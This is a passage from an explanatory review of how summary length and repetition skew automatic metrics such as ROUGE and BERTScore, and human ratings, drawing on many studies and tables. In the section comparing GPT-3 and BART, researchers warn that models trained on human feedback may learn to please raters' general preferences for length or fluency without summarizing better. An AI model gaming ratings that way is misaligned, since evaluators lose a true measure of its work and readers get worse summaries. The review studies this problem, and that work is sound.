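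Some of that rise may be unrelated to the reference. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and measured how similar the comments were to one another at each length. Because different people wrote the comments, they serve much the same purpose as the wrong references.

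| Embedding model | Average cosine at 10 words | Average cosine at 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

The values for a third model, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. BGE and mpnet were both trained to compare sentences, so that kind of training doesn't always prevent the effect of length. In DeBERTa and BGE, the embeddings of longer comments lie closer to a direction that all the comments share, so unrelated long texts get similar embeddings.

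The experiment lengthened both texts in each pair, whereas a longer summary is compared with a fixed reference, so the figures don't apply directly to summary evaluation. Sun and colleagues also used older embedding models. They didn't repeat their test with the wrong references, so it's unclear how much of the rise in scores up to 100 words came from better content.

BERTScore instead gives every word its own embedding and pairs it with the most similar word in the other text. A longer summary gives each reference word more possible matches, which tends to raise recall. It also contains more words with no close counterpart in the reference, which lowers precision, so the combined score can rise or fall. With the right references, Guo and Vosoughi found that the score rose with length on CNN/Daily Mail and fell on Reddit, while on WikiHow at least one of the three models moved in the opposite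 direction to the average. With the wrong references, it fell on all three collections. They suggest that longer text dilutes meaning.

Small changes in BERTScore are easy to underestimate because its scores cluster in a narrow band. In *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization*, Janakiraman and Ghoraani (2025) found that the average score fell from 0.857 to 0.854, or 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, as summaries by 17 language models grew from 50 to 150 tokens. In *References Matter*, only 0.4 points separated the best of four language models from the worst on one set of news articles, so a small shift due to length could reorder models of similar quality.

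BERTScore can also be insensitive to missing words. In *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023) removed words at regular intervals from summaries of company reports and checked whether each metric scored the intact version higher. ROUGE-2 did so 96% of the time and ROUGE-1 83%, but BERTScore only 61%. Removing words also damages grammar, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, the result is a reason not to treat similar BERTScores as proof that two summaries are equally complete.

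### Longer documents and different references

More recent studies support Guo and Vosoughi's decision to hold source length constant, because they found that scores fall as sources get longer. In *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), GPT-5's ROUGE-L falls from 0.37 on shorter documents to 0.29 on documents approaching 64,000 tokens. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports a similar decline for summaries of several news articles at once, and attributes it to the fact that longer sources must be compressed more.

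If a system also writes longer summaries of longer documents, a plain comparison would show its longest summaries scoring worst, even if the extra words improved every one of them. *When Bigger Isn't Better* relies more on BERTScore than on ROUGE-L here because BERTScore compares meaning instead of exact words. For most models, BERTScore fell by 0.01 to 0.02 (1 to 2 points) from short to long sources, several times the gap between the four language models above.

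Among very long outputs, higher scores can also go with more text. *STRUCTSURVEY* (Pedinotti and Santus, 2026) compares a system's surveys of scientific literature with 33 published surveys. The system's ROUGE-1 recall was on average 2.9 points higher than that of systems with simpler retrieval, while precision stayed about the same. Both measures are based on the same count of matching words, so higher recall with similar precision suggests that the system's surveys were also longer. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from finding better material and how much from writing more.

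The choice of reference also affects how metrics rank systems. *References Matter* drew one of 11 human-written references at random for each of 100 news articles, ranked 20 systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. It compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.51 for ROUGE-1, so two rankings put about three quarters of system pairs in the same order. It was 0.79 for BERTScore and 0.76 for METEOR, a word-matching metric that also accepts synonyms.

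That advantage did not hold on a collection with more varied kinds of text, where BERTScore's average was only 0.17, against 0.53 for ROUGE-1, though with just four systems to rank. On DUC 2004, where references and system summaries had to stay within 75 characters, ROUGE-1 reached 0.99. The researchers suspect that the short required length explains the stability. This remains a guess because the study didn't vary length separately from wording, but a reference's length does affect how much text F1 rewards. A system that overshoots a 40-word reference may fall short of a 70-word one for the same article.

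### Summaries much longer than their references

Language models have made it common for summaries to be longer than their references. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models on five collections. The human summaries were shorter relative to the source on all five. When a summary is already much longer than its reference, additional text can lower F1 sharply. A summary three times as long as its reference can't have an F1 above 0.5.

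*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) gives a clear example, although it covers language model answers in general, not summaries specifically. Prompting gemma-2-9b for a brief answer changed its ROUGE-L scores as follows.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Approximate length relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.3 | 57.0 | 2.7 times |
| Brief | 41.5 | 46.0 | 1.1 times |

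The last column is recall divided by precision, which gives the summary's length relative to the reference because both scores use the same number of matches. The harmonic mean of average precision and average recall rises from about 31 to 44, so a system that wrote less gained far more than Sun and colleagues' random system gained by writing more. The prompt didn't help every model. Falcon-11B's precision fell from 24.0 to 21.8, and its recall hardly changed.

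Averages over several collections can hide these opposite effects. Janakiraman and Ghoraani found that ROUGE-1 F1 hardly changed as the token limit for their 17 models rose from 50 to 100 to 150 (0.241, 0.250 and 0.249). But their seven collections range from news articles with one-sentence references to medical papers with full abstracts. A limit of 150 tokens is generous for matching a single sentence but tight for an abstract, so F1 could be falling on the news articles and rising on the medical papers while the average stays flat. The samples were also small, at 30 documents per collection.

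SummaC, another automatic score in the same study, changed much more. It measures whether the source supports the summary's statements, and it fell from 0.486 at 50 tokens to 0.290 at 100 and 0.281 at 150. Janakiraman and Ghoraani conclude that longer summaries contain more factual errors. That is plausible, since each added statement could be wrong, but they had no human count of errors for comparison. The drop could also reflect how SummaC handles longer text.

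Language models sometimes write summaries that are shorter than the references. *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) reports that references averaged 878 tokens for film scripts and 859 for books, while GPT-4o's summaries averaged 714 and 734. On such collections, a model that wrote somewhat more would come closer to the reference length.

Some researchers now try to control for length by restricting the references. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) compares summaries only for articles whose human-written summaries have 95 to 105 words. This removes one source of variation and keeps very short references from capping F1. But it doesn't by itself fix the length of the generated summaries, so two models can still differ in how far they exceed the reference length.

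## How length affects human ratings

Researchers usually test an automatic score by checking how closely it matches human ratings. But human ratings also tend to rise with length, so a score can match them and still favor longer summaries. A longer summary may deserve its higher rating if the extra sentences add useful information. Extra length can raise a summary's rating when raters compare it with the article, but lower the rating when they compare it with a short reference summary.

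### Experiments that changed the length

In an early experiment, reported in *Evaluating sentence compression*, Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2011) used a program to shorten 250 individual sentences to various lengths by deleting words. Judges rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived and how grammatical the result was. Both ratings fell steadily as the program deleted more.

A clumsy program could produce that pattern by itself, so the researchers also shortened 50 sentences by hand, keeping anywhere from under 10% of the words to all of them. Clever cuts could tighten a sentence up to a point, but ratings dropped steeply once less than 40% of it was left. The researchers concluded that a difference of only 5 percentage points in the share of words kept can change a rating by as much as 0.1. That difference is about one word in a 24-word sentence, the average length they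 report.

An effect of that size matters when the systems being compared perform similarly. Napoles and colleagues repeated a published comparison of two compression systems, one by James Clarke and Mirella Lapata and the other by Ryan McDonald. This time both systems kept the same share of the words.

| Comparison | System | Words kept | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Clarke and Lapata | 78.4% | 3.76 | 3.53 |
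| Published | McDonald | 68.5% | 3.50 | 3.17 |
| Equal length | Clarke and Lapata | 64.1% | 3.83 | 3.66 |
| Equal length | McDonald | 64.2% | 3.94 | 3.87 |

The order reversed, although the new differences were not statistically significant with 100 sentences. Length probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. At 0.1 per 5 points, the ten extra points in the published comparison would add at most 0.2 to a rating, but Clarke and Lapata's system had led by 0.26 for meaning and 0.36 for grammar. The new comparison also used a new implementation of Clarke and Lapata's system and different judges, who rated McDonald's system 0.4 to 0.7 higher than the first group had.

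Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on whole summaries. They took sentences from the start of each article, up to 50, 70, 90 or 110 words. Three workers compared each summary with the reference, assuming as instructed that the reference contained all the key points. They rated informativeness and verbosity from 1 to 7, where a high verbosity rating meant that the summary was *not* verbose.

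| Cap | Average words | Informativeness | Gain per 10 extra words | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.0 | 4.13 | | 4.58 |
| 70 | 53.4 | 4.55 | 0.27 | 4.35 |
| 90 | 75.1 | 4.94 | 0.18 | 4.42 |
| 110 | 92.5 | 5.22 | 0.16 | 4.32 |

Each longer summary contains every sentence of the shorter ones, so it can't be less informative, and the raters were right to score it higher. The gain per word shrinks as the summaries get longer, probably because news stories put the main facts first.

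The verbosity ratings are more worrying. The longest summaries had more than twice as many words as the shortest, but their verbosity ratings differed by only about a quarter of a point and followed no clear trend. If a researcher averaged the informativeness and verbosity ratings, the score would still rise with each increase in length, from 4.36 to 4.77. Adding a question about verbosity therefore doesn't necessarily offset the effect of length on informativeness ratings.

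### Comparisons between systems

When different systems write the summaries, length and quality are harder to separate. Sun and colleagues also collected ratings of six systems' summaries of 60 articles from Newsroom, a collection of news articles with summaries. The systems' average summary lengths ranged from 31 to 79 words, and the correlation between average length and informativeness rating was 0.96.

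Six systems are very few, and their informativeness ratings ranged only from 2.96 to 3.36. But the lowest rating suggests that length mattered. It went to the system that represented the best result that copying from the article could achieve, and that system's summaries were the shortest. Its stitched-together fragments may also have been hard to read.

The questions meant to favor short summaries didn't do so here either. Ratings for verbosity and unnecessary content, where higher was better, correlated with length at 0.73 and 0.64, so raters tended to find systems with longer summaries less verbose and less padded. Neither correlation is significant with six systems. Some raters may also have misread the scale for unnecessary content, since they were asked how much a summary had, but a high number meant none.

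A larger set of ratings comes from a team that trained language models in 2020 to write summaries people preferred. Its paid labelers rated the overall quality of CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 1 to 7. The first three sentences of each article, used as a summary, averaged 475 characters and scored 6.23. The human-written reference summaries averaged 314 characters and scored 5.54.

The team also estimated how much each system's rating rose, on average, for every 100 extra characters in its summaries. In the table, the small models have 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the large ones have 6.7 billion. T5 is another language model, trained by a different group.

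| Source of the summaries | Average characters | Average rating | Gain per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model trained on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Small model trained on Reddit summaries | 138 | 4.26 | 0.68 |
| Small model, no summary training | 141 | 4.11 | 0.63 |
| Large model, no summary training | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| Small model trained on Reddit preferences | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
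| Large model trained on Reddit preferences | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Large model trained on CNN/Daily Mail | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

Every gain is positive. The six systems that averaged under 200 characters gained 0.69 points per 100 characters on average, and the four longer ones gained 0.29, so here too the benefit shrinks as summaries get longer. The gain for the first three sentences, 0.34, is close to what Sun and colleagues found by changing the length directly. If a word takes about six characters including the space, their last two steps come to roughly 0.3 points per 100 characters. The match may be partly luck, since raters judged overall quality in one study and informativeness in the other.

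Length alone doesn't determine the rating. The references, T5 and the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail all averaged between 300 and 316 characters, but their ratings ranged from 5.40 to 5.92.

The 0.69-point lead of the first three sentences over the references also has more than one cause. The team estimated that the first three sentences would have scored 5.68 if they had been the references' average length, which would cut the lead to 0.14. But the references also had faults. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers rated the first three sentences at least 3 points above the reference. From the labelers' explanations, the team found that 13 of those 20 references left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. Key points were missing because the news sites often wrote their highlights for people who had already seen the headline.

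Excluding those 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5, nearly as much as adjusting for length does. The two estimates overlap because a reference that omits a key point is often shorter as a result, so a rater who marks it down may be responding to the missing point rather than the length.

### Choosing between two summaries

The same team asked labelers to choose one summary from each pair, then measured how often they chose the longer one and how often a second labeler made the same choice. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same settings, so a difference in quality between systems can't explain the result.

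| Pairs of summaries from | Longer summary matched the choice | Second labeler agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on Reddit summaries | 54.4% | 68.6% |
| Large model trained on Reddit summaries | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| Large model trained on Reddit preferences | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| Large model trained on CNN/Daily Mail | 62.4% | 66.9% |

The first three rows are for summaries of Reddit posts, and the last is for news articles. If length had no connection with preference, labelers would choose the longer summary about half the time. On Reddit posts, they chose it only slightly more often than that. On news articles, always picking the longer summary would have predicted a labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler did. The 4.5-point gap is about the size of the standard error on the labelers' agreement.

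Length may have a weaker effect on Reddit because the summaries vary less in length. The team trained its Reddit models on summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and when two summaries are nearly the same length, raters have little extra material to reward.

Raters also approve of good cuts. In one experiment, labelers edited existing summaries to improve them, and other labelers chose between the original and the edited version without being told which was which. The second group preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer and 76.2% of the time when it was shorter. If raters simply wanted more text, most of the shorter versions would have lost. Longer edits may have done better because adding a missing fact is easier than finding something worth removing.

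### What raters compare the summary with

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* gives the clearest evidence that the rating method can change the effect of length. For this study, Liu and colleagues built a set of human ratings called RoSE. On 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, they had workers from the same pool rate summaries by 12 systems in several ways:

- In the *prior* ratings, workers saw only the summary. They imagined that it summarized a longer news article and rated how good it was.
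- In the *article-based* ratings, they saw the article and rated how well the summary captured all of its important points and only those.
- In the *reference-based* ratings, they rated how similar the summary's information was to that of the reference.

Workers gave all three ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. In a separate task, they checked which facts from the reference each summary contained. The researchers used these checks to compute a score that penalized summaries longer than the reference.

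The next table shows how each rating correlated with length. The first column of numbers gives the correlation calculated from one average per system. The second gives the correlation calculated separately among the summaries of each article, then averaged over articles.

| Rating | Correlation across systems | Correlation within articles |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (summary only) | 0.833 | 0.431 |
| Article-based | 0.875 | 0.545 |
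| Reference-based | −0.550 | −0.107 |
| Reference facts, with length penalty | −0.296 | −0.007 |

The first row suggests that raters prefer longer summaries before they know anything about the article. They may be reacting to the amount of detail, or to some other quality shared by the systems that write longer summaries, such as smoother prose. They can't be rewarding coverage of the article's main points, because they don't know what those points are.

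The prior and article-based ratings correlated at 0.926 across systems, even though seeing the article should have changed the ratings a good deal. Raters also agreed with each other less when they had the article than when they had only the summary, with a *Krippendorff's alpha* of 0.22 compared with 0.35. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Among four workers who had each rated about 20 articles, a worker's article-based ratings correlated at 0.404 with their own prior ratings, but at only 0.188 with other people's article-based ratings. Four workers are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that people partly judge summaries by personal taste even when asked to check them against an article.

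Another, more favorable explanation for the second row is that longer summaries in RoSE contained more of the reference's facts. Before the length penalty, the share of facts found ranged from 36.4% for the shortest system to 44.5% for the longest, and this share's correlation with average length across the 12 systems was about 0.76. Raters who ignored length and rewarded only coverage would still have tended to favor the longer systems. The article-based correlation of 0.875 probably reflects both real coverage and the preference seen in the prior ratings, but the two can't be separated in this study.

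The reference-based ratings instead tend to fall as summaries get longer, because all 12 systems wrote more than the references did. Details that weren't in the reference made a summary less similar to it, even if a reader would have wanted them. With 12 systems, a correlation of −0.550 falls just short of conventional significance. The within-article correlation in the last row is close to zero because the researchers set the strength of the penalty to remove the correlation with length.

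The choice of rating also changes which automatic scores look good. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* reports that ROUGE-1's rank correlation across systems was 0.840 with the reference-based ratings but −0.212 with the article-based ones. For chrF, a character-based score, the correlations were 0.199 and 0.424. In Guo and Vosoughi's test with the wrong references, chrF was among the scores that rose most with length. A researcher who validates automatic scores against article-based ratings may therefore choose one partly because it, like the raters, tends to score longer summaries higher.

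### Equal lengths and unequal ratings

In a second comparison on the same articles, Liu and colleagues included GPT-3, an early large language model not trained on this collection, and BART, a smaller model trained on it. Both models' summaries averaged 69.5 words.

| Summaries | Words | Prior | Article-based | Reference-based | Reference facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7% |
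| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8% |
| References | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | | |

Raters preferred GPT-3's summaries when they had no reference summary and BART's when they had one, and length can't explain either preference. Raters already favored GPT-3 in the prior ratings, before they could check the content, so something about its writing appealed to them. The researchers warn that models trained on human feedback may learn to satisfy general preferences like this instead of summarizing better.

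One example from the study shows both differences. The article is about a football match in which the Arsenal goalkeeper David Ospina collided with Chelsea's Oscar. The reference has 29 words. BRIO, a system trained on CNN/Daily Mail, wrote 44 words and included 77% of the reference's facts, such as the goalkeeper's name and the substitution at half-time. GPT-3 wrote 58 words and included 33% of the facts. It omitted the goalkeeper's name and the substitution, and added that television pundits thought the referee should have penalized the collision. Raters given the article scored GPT-3 4.00 and BRIO 3.33, while raters given the reference scored GPT-3 3.33 and BRIO 3.66.

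Neither judgment is clearly wrong. The pundits' opinion is real information about the dispute, but the reference's writer left it out. Raters who compare a summary with the reference treat that writer's choices as correct, while raters who compare it with the article each decide what matters.

Smaller changes to the rating task can also affect scores. Napoles and colleagues found that judges rated the grammar of the same shortened sentences about 0.3 points higher when they didn't see the originals. In two experiments by Sun and colleagues, opening sentences of similar length scored 3.36 for informativeness in the experiment comparing six systems, but 4.94 in the one where raters compared them with a reference. A reference gives raters a short list of points to look for, which a summary may cover more easily than a whole article.

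Researchers can also tell raters how much to care about length. The team that trained models on preferences gave its labelers a list of six qualities to consider when comparing summaries, with more weight on those near the top. The first was whether the summary represented the post well, and conciseness came fifth. Labelers who chose a longer summary because it covered more were following those instructions, so their preferences may not show which summary is best for a busy reader.

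### When shorter human summaries win

Raters don't always find longer summaries more informative. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues (not the group behind RoSE) had people compare human-written reference summaries with those of five recent language models. Although the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, raters ranked them above each model's summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons and gave them higher average ratings for informativeness and faithfulness.

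A preference for length doesn't easily explain this result, but raters may still have had one. The study didn't test whether ratings rose with length within each model's summaries, and the human summaries might have won by even more if raters hadn't favored length. The study shows that differences in content can outweigh any advantage the models got from writing more.

The references in this study were also better suited to the task than the CNN/Daily Mail highlights. They included editors' synopses of Chinese novels and official summaries of European Union laws, whose writers had set out to cover the whole source. The sources were also often very long, and a model can write a long summary of a long source and still miss much of what matters. When language models rated the study's summaries of research papers, the lead of the human-written summaries in informativeness grew from 0.18 points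 on the shortest third of the papers to 0.54 on the longest third.

The rating procedure was stricter too. The researchers accepted the 167 of 787 applicants whose ratings agreed well enough with experts' ratings. The raters scored informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately, using written descriptions of each score, before ranking the summaries overall. This may have reduced the influence of a general preference for detailed or fluent text, but the researchers didn't compare their procedure with a looser one.

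Even these raters didn't reward brevity much. The guidelines defined conciseness as brevity without repetition or padding, and the models' summaries were longer relative to the source. But on a subset of 120 documents, the human summaries won only 49% of comparisons for conciseness, against 71% for informativeness. Raters may have judged conciseness by whether they noticed padding rather than by word count. Sun and colleagues' flat verbosity ratings fit this explanation.

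The researchers' instructions to the models asked for specific content, such as a novel's main plot and ending or a law's scope and obligations, but set no word limit. The models could use up to 1,024 tokens. They might have written shorter summaries if asked, so the results don't show how the human and model summaries would compare at equal length.

People also differ on how long a summary should be. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) describes a Norwegian collection in which three people each summarized the same 33 articles. Their summaries averaged 263, 129 and 83 tokens. Summaries from the six language models in the study averaged between 91 and 182 tokens, so every model's average was below one person's and above another's. If raters disagree about length as much as these writers did, their average score may not reflect what any one of them wants.

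### Whether longer summaries help readers

Ratings measure preference, and people may not prefer the summary that helps them most. Studies of search engines come closer to measuring usefulness. A *snippet* is the short text under each link in a list of search results that helps the user decide whether to open the page. In one laboratory study, 53 people searched a collection of news articles with four kinds of result, ranging from a title alone to a title with four snippets. They generally preferred the longer results.

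However, extra text doesn't reliably make searching easier. *What snippet size is needed in mobile web search?* found that people searching on mobile phones took longer with long snippets and got no better results. Many phones show only a few results at once, so a longer snippet pushes other results off the screen.

*The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search* (Sachse, 2019) found that the best snippet length depended on the task. Short snippets lowered search performance and people's ratings, whatever they were looking for. Five-line snippets worked better than medium ones when people wanted to reach a particular website, but worse when they wanted to learn about a topic.

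A snippet helps someone choose what to read, while many people read a summary so that they can skip the article. A better test of a summary's usefulness would be whether readers can answer questions about the article afterwards, and how long they need. Napoles and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of compression systems that used such questions. The system that did better in it kept about 5 percentage points more of the text than its rival, so even a practical test can favor a system for keeping more text.

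Readers with a real question may also value different things in a summary than raters do when working through someone else's articles. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) had 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, submit questions from their own work. For each question, two language models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, each summarized the same ten research abstracts twice, once with access to a description of the volunteer's background and once without. The volunteers then compared the summaries in pairs and could reject both if neither met their needs.

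Over 420 comparisons, the readers strongly preferred DeepSeek, which won 73% of its first-round comparisons with Llama. They also tended to prefer DeepSeek summaries personalized to their background over its generic ones, with odds of 1.86 to 1, or a probability of about 65%. The study's estimates imply a smaller advantage for personalized summaries from Llama, about 1.4 to 1.

These results suggest that a summary's value depends on the reader, so no single length is likely to suit everyone. But Cachola and colleagues didn't analyze how length affected the choices. DeepSeek's summaries may have been longer than Llama's, and personalization may have changed length as well as content. The researchers have released their data, so others could check whether readers preferred the longer summary when both came from the same model.

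## How repetition affects human ratings

A longer summary can earn a higher rating by covering more of the article, but repeating a sentence adds length without covering anything new. People say they would rate a summary lower for repeating itself. How much repetition lowers their overall ratings in practice is harder to establish, because most relevant studies also changed other things.

### How researchers ask about repetition

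DUC assessors rated several aspects of a summary's language separately, including its *non-redundancy*. *MeanSum* (2018), which presents a system for summarizing customer reviews, uses a version of this criterion, under which a summary should have "no unnecessary repetition". Unnecessary repetition can be a repeated sentence, a repeated fact, or a noun phrase such as "Bill Clinton" repeated where "he" would do.

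If DUC's assessors used the same definition, the reader who told Daumé that the question covered just wording was only partly right, because the definition also includes repeated facts. But raters give one score for all three forms of repetition. A low score could mean that the summary stated the same fact three times, which wastes a lot of space, or that it kept using a politician's full name, which doesn't.

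Raters can judge whether a summary repeats itself without reading the source. MeanSum's workers didn't see the reviews when they judged non-redundancy. In the German data behind *Towards Human-Free Automatic Quality Evaluation of German Summarization* (2021), two experts and 24 crowd workers rated each of 50 summaries for non-redundancy and overall quality from the summary alone. They read the source only for later questions about usefulness and informativeness. Repetition therefore takes less work to check than missing facts, but a rater who hasn't read the article may not know whether "police killed the gunman" and "officers shot the attacker" describe one death or two.

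It also matters whether a rating counts repeats or measures their severity. In the 2003 questionnaire that Radev and colleagues reprint, raters report how many times a summary repeats itself. The five-point rubric in *OpinioRAG* (2025), another project on reviews, measures severity instead, giving a 3 to a summary with occasional repetition that doesn't disrupt reading. A count tends to rise with length because a longer summary has more sentences that could repeat one another. A severity rating may not rise with length, since one repeat is less noticeable among ten sentences than among three.

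### Counting repetition by program

Programs can also measure redundancy, usually by counting repeated words. Xiao and Carenini (2020), in *Systematically Exploring Redundancy Reduction in Summarizing Long Documents*, use two such measures. The first is the *unique n-gram ratio*:

unique n-gram ratio = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

A lower ratio means more repetition. The second, the *normalized inverse of diversity* (NID), uses entropy, which is highest when every word in the text occurs only once:

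NID = 1 − entropy / log(number of words)

The highest possible entropy is the logarithm of the word count, so NID is 0 when no word repeats and rises with repetition.

*AREDSUM* (Bi, Jha and colleagues, 2020) uses a third measure, the share of a new sentence's n-grams that already appear in the summary. The table shows all three measures for short summaries of the bank siege. Each summary has eight words and seven word pairs, counting the pair that spans the two sentences.

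| Summary | Unique word ratio | Unique word-pair ratio | NID | Share of second sentence's words already used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police killed the gunman. Police killed the gunman. | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Police killed the gunman. Officers shot him dead. | 8/8 = 1.00 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Police killed the gunman. The gunman killed hostages. | 5/8 = 0.63 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

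All the measures score the exact copy as redundant, but they rank the other two summaries in the wrong order. The second summary repeats its only fact in new words and scores as perfectly non-redundant. The third adds a fact but reuses three words, so it scores as more redundant. In the third, a human rater would probably object only to the second "the gunman", which could be replaced with "he".

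Comparing meanings can help with paraphrases. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) defines redundancy as the average similarity between all pairs of sentences in a summary:

redundancy = (sum of Sim(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all i ≠ j) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of sentences, and Sim is the similarity in meaning between two of them. A repeated sentence raises this average less in longer summaries. Suppose unrelated sentences have a similarity of 0.30 and the summary contains one exact repeat, with a similarity of 1. In a five-sentence summary, the repeat is one of ten pairs and raises the average from 0.30 to 0.37. In a ten-sentence summary, it is one of 45 pairs and raises the average only to 0.32. Bi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each new sentence with the most similar earlier one, which flags a copy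 however long the summary is.

### Why long documents lead to repetitive summaries

An extractive system typically scores each sentence for importance and picks the highest-scoring ones. A scientific paper may state its main finding in the introduction, the results and the conclusion. If the system scores each sentence independently, all three statements can score highly and end up in the summary.

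Sets of articles on one topic create the same problem. In *Query Focused Multi-Document Summarization with Distant Supervision*, Xu and Lapata (2020) worked with DUC data in which each 250-word summary had to cover 25 or 32 documents. Their system lowers a sentence's score if the sentence overlaps with those already chosen.

Xiao and Carenini found more redundancy in longer source documents:

| Collection | Average words per document | NID |
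|---|---|---|
| XSum (news) | 429 | 0.188 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 823 | 0.205 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 3,142 | 0.255 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 6,081 | 0.267 |

Some of this trend is probably arithmetic. A long text has to reuse words even if it never repeats a fact, so its entropy grows more slowly than the maximum in the formula. Xiao and Carenini removed very common words when they calculated the unique n-gram ratio, to reduce the effect of length, but the long documents still scored as more redundant.

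Comparing the summaries themselves is fairer, because every system had the same 200-word limit. The basic system picks sentences by importance alone. *Trigram blocking* skips any sentence that shares a run of three words with one already chosen. A third method, MMR-Select+, lowers each candidate's importance score by a penalty for similarity to the sentences already chosen.

| Summaries | PubMed: unique words | PubMed: ROUGE-1 | arXiv: unique words | arXiv: ROUGE-1 |
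|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system | 53.0% | 45.18 | 52.2% | 43.77 |
| MMR-Select+ | 53.9% | 45.39 | 52.8% | 43.87 |
| Trigram blocking | 57.6% | 43.33 | 56.1% | 42.75 |
| Human-written references | 56.7% | | 58.9% | |

The basic system repeated words more than the human writers did, although the writers had no 200-word limit. Source length doesn't fully explain the redundancy in the summaries, which first rose and then fell as the source documents grew longer.

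Trigram blocking raised ROUGE on news, but on PubMed it lowered ROUGE-1 by almost two points and produced summaries with less repetition than the references. Sentences in PubMed papers average 35 words, against 20 in CNN/Daily Mail articles, so they have nearly twice as many three-word runs that could match. Some of those runs are technical terms that any good summary would repeat. Xiao and Carenini report that about 36% of the selected sentences broke the trigram-blocking rule, while only about 10% counted as redundant under a version of the similarity penalty.

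A low redundancy score is therefore not a reliable sign that readers will prefer a summary. The study has no human ratings to check this against. Xiao and Carenini planned to collect some but pointed out that raters of scientific summaries would need specialist knowledge.

### Asking people how much repetition should cost

Sai, Dixit and colleagues tested repetition more directly in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021). They took human-written references from six text-generation tasks, including summarization, and damaged them with 34 kinds of edit. Most edits targeted one quality, such as fluency. One edit for summaries repeated sentences.

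Fifteen annotators gave the edits penalties from 0 to 10, and agreed well with one another (0.79, where 1 would be complete agreement). The researchers then checked whether 25 automatic metrics lowered their scores by a matching amount. Most were not sensitive enough to the repeated sentences. ROUGE was likely to fall short because an exact copy of a sentence lowers F1 only slightly. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that several metrics built on language models even give a higher score to a text with extra copies of its last four words.

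The annotators' penalties show that people object to repetition in principle, but we can't predict the ratings of real systems from these penalties. The annotators scored types of edits rather than whole systems, and they already knew what was wrong with the text. An ordinary rater has to notice the repetition and then weigh it against everything else in the summary.

It's also unclear what the penalties measure, because Sai and colleagues describe the annotators' question in two ways. On the project's web page, they say they asked how much annotators would lower their score on seeing the problem. In the paper, they say they asked how much the edit changes the meaning. Repeating a sentence word for word doesn't change a summary's meaning, so an annotator who took the second question literally could give a penalty of zero and still find the summary annoying.

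A stricter test would repeat a sentence in some summaries, leave others unedited, and ask raters only for an overall score. Half the edits could add the repeated sentence, which would show whether extra length makes up for the repetition. The other half could replace another sentence with it, which would keep length roughly constant.

### Overall ratings of more and less repetitive systems

The evidence comes from systems that differ in more than redundancy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Bi and colleagues had two people rank summaries of news articles, 20 for each of two collections. Summaries from their redundancy-reducing system ranked better on both redundancy and overall quality.

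The result is consistent with raters disliking repetition, but it is weak evidence. The new system also ranked better on informativeness, so the raters may have preferred it for what it included. This is expected in extractive summaries, where dropping a redundant sentence often makes room for a useful one. The researchers also chose cases in which the systems' ROUGE scores differed, which probably exaggerated the usual difference between the systems.

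Asking about each quality separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because one fault can lower several ratings. *Massive Multi-Document Summarization of Product Reviews with Weak Supervision* (2020) used the five DUC language questions to compare its own system with two simple methods, one that joined the opening sentences of several reviews and one that used a single complete review as the summary. Both simple methods used only sentences written by people, yet raters gave the joined sentences 3.45 for grammar and the complete reviews 4.09. Opening sentences may be less grammatical than the rest of a review, but raters may also have marked down the grammar because the text as a whole read badly. A poor overall impression could lower a non-redundancy score in the same way.

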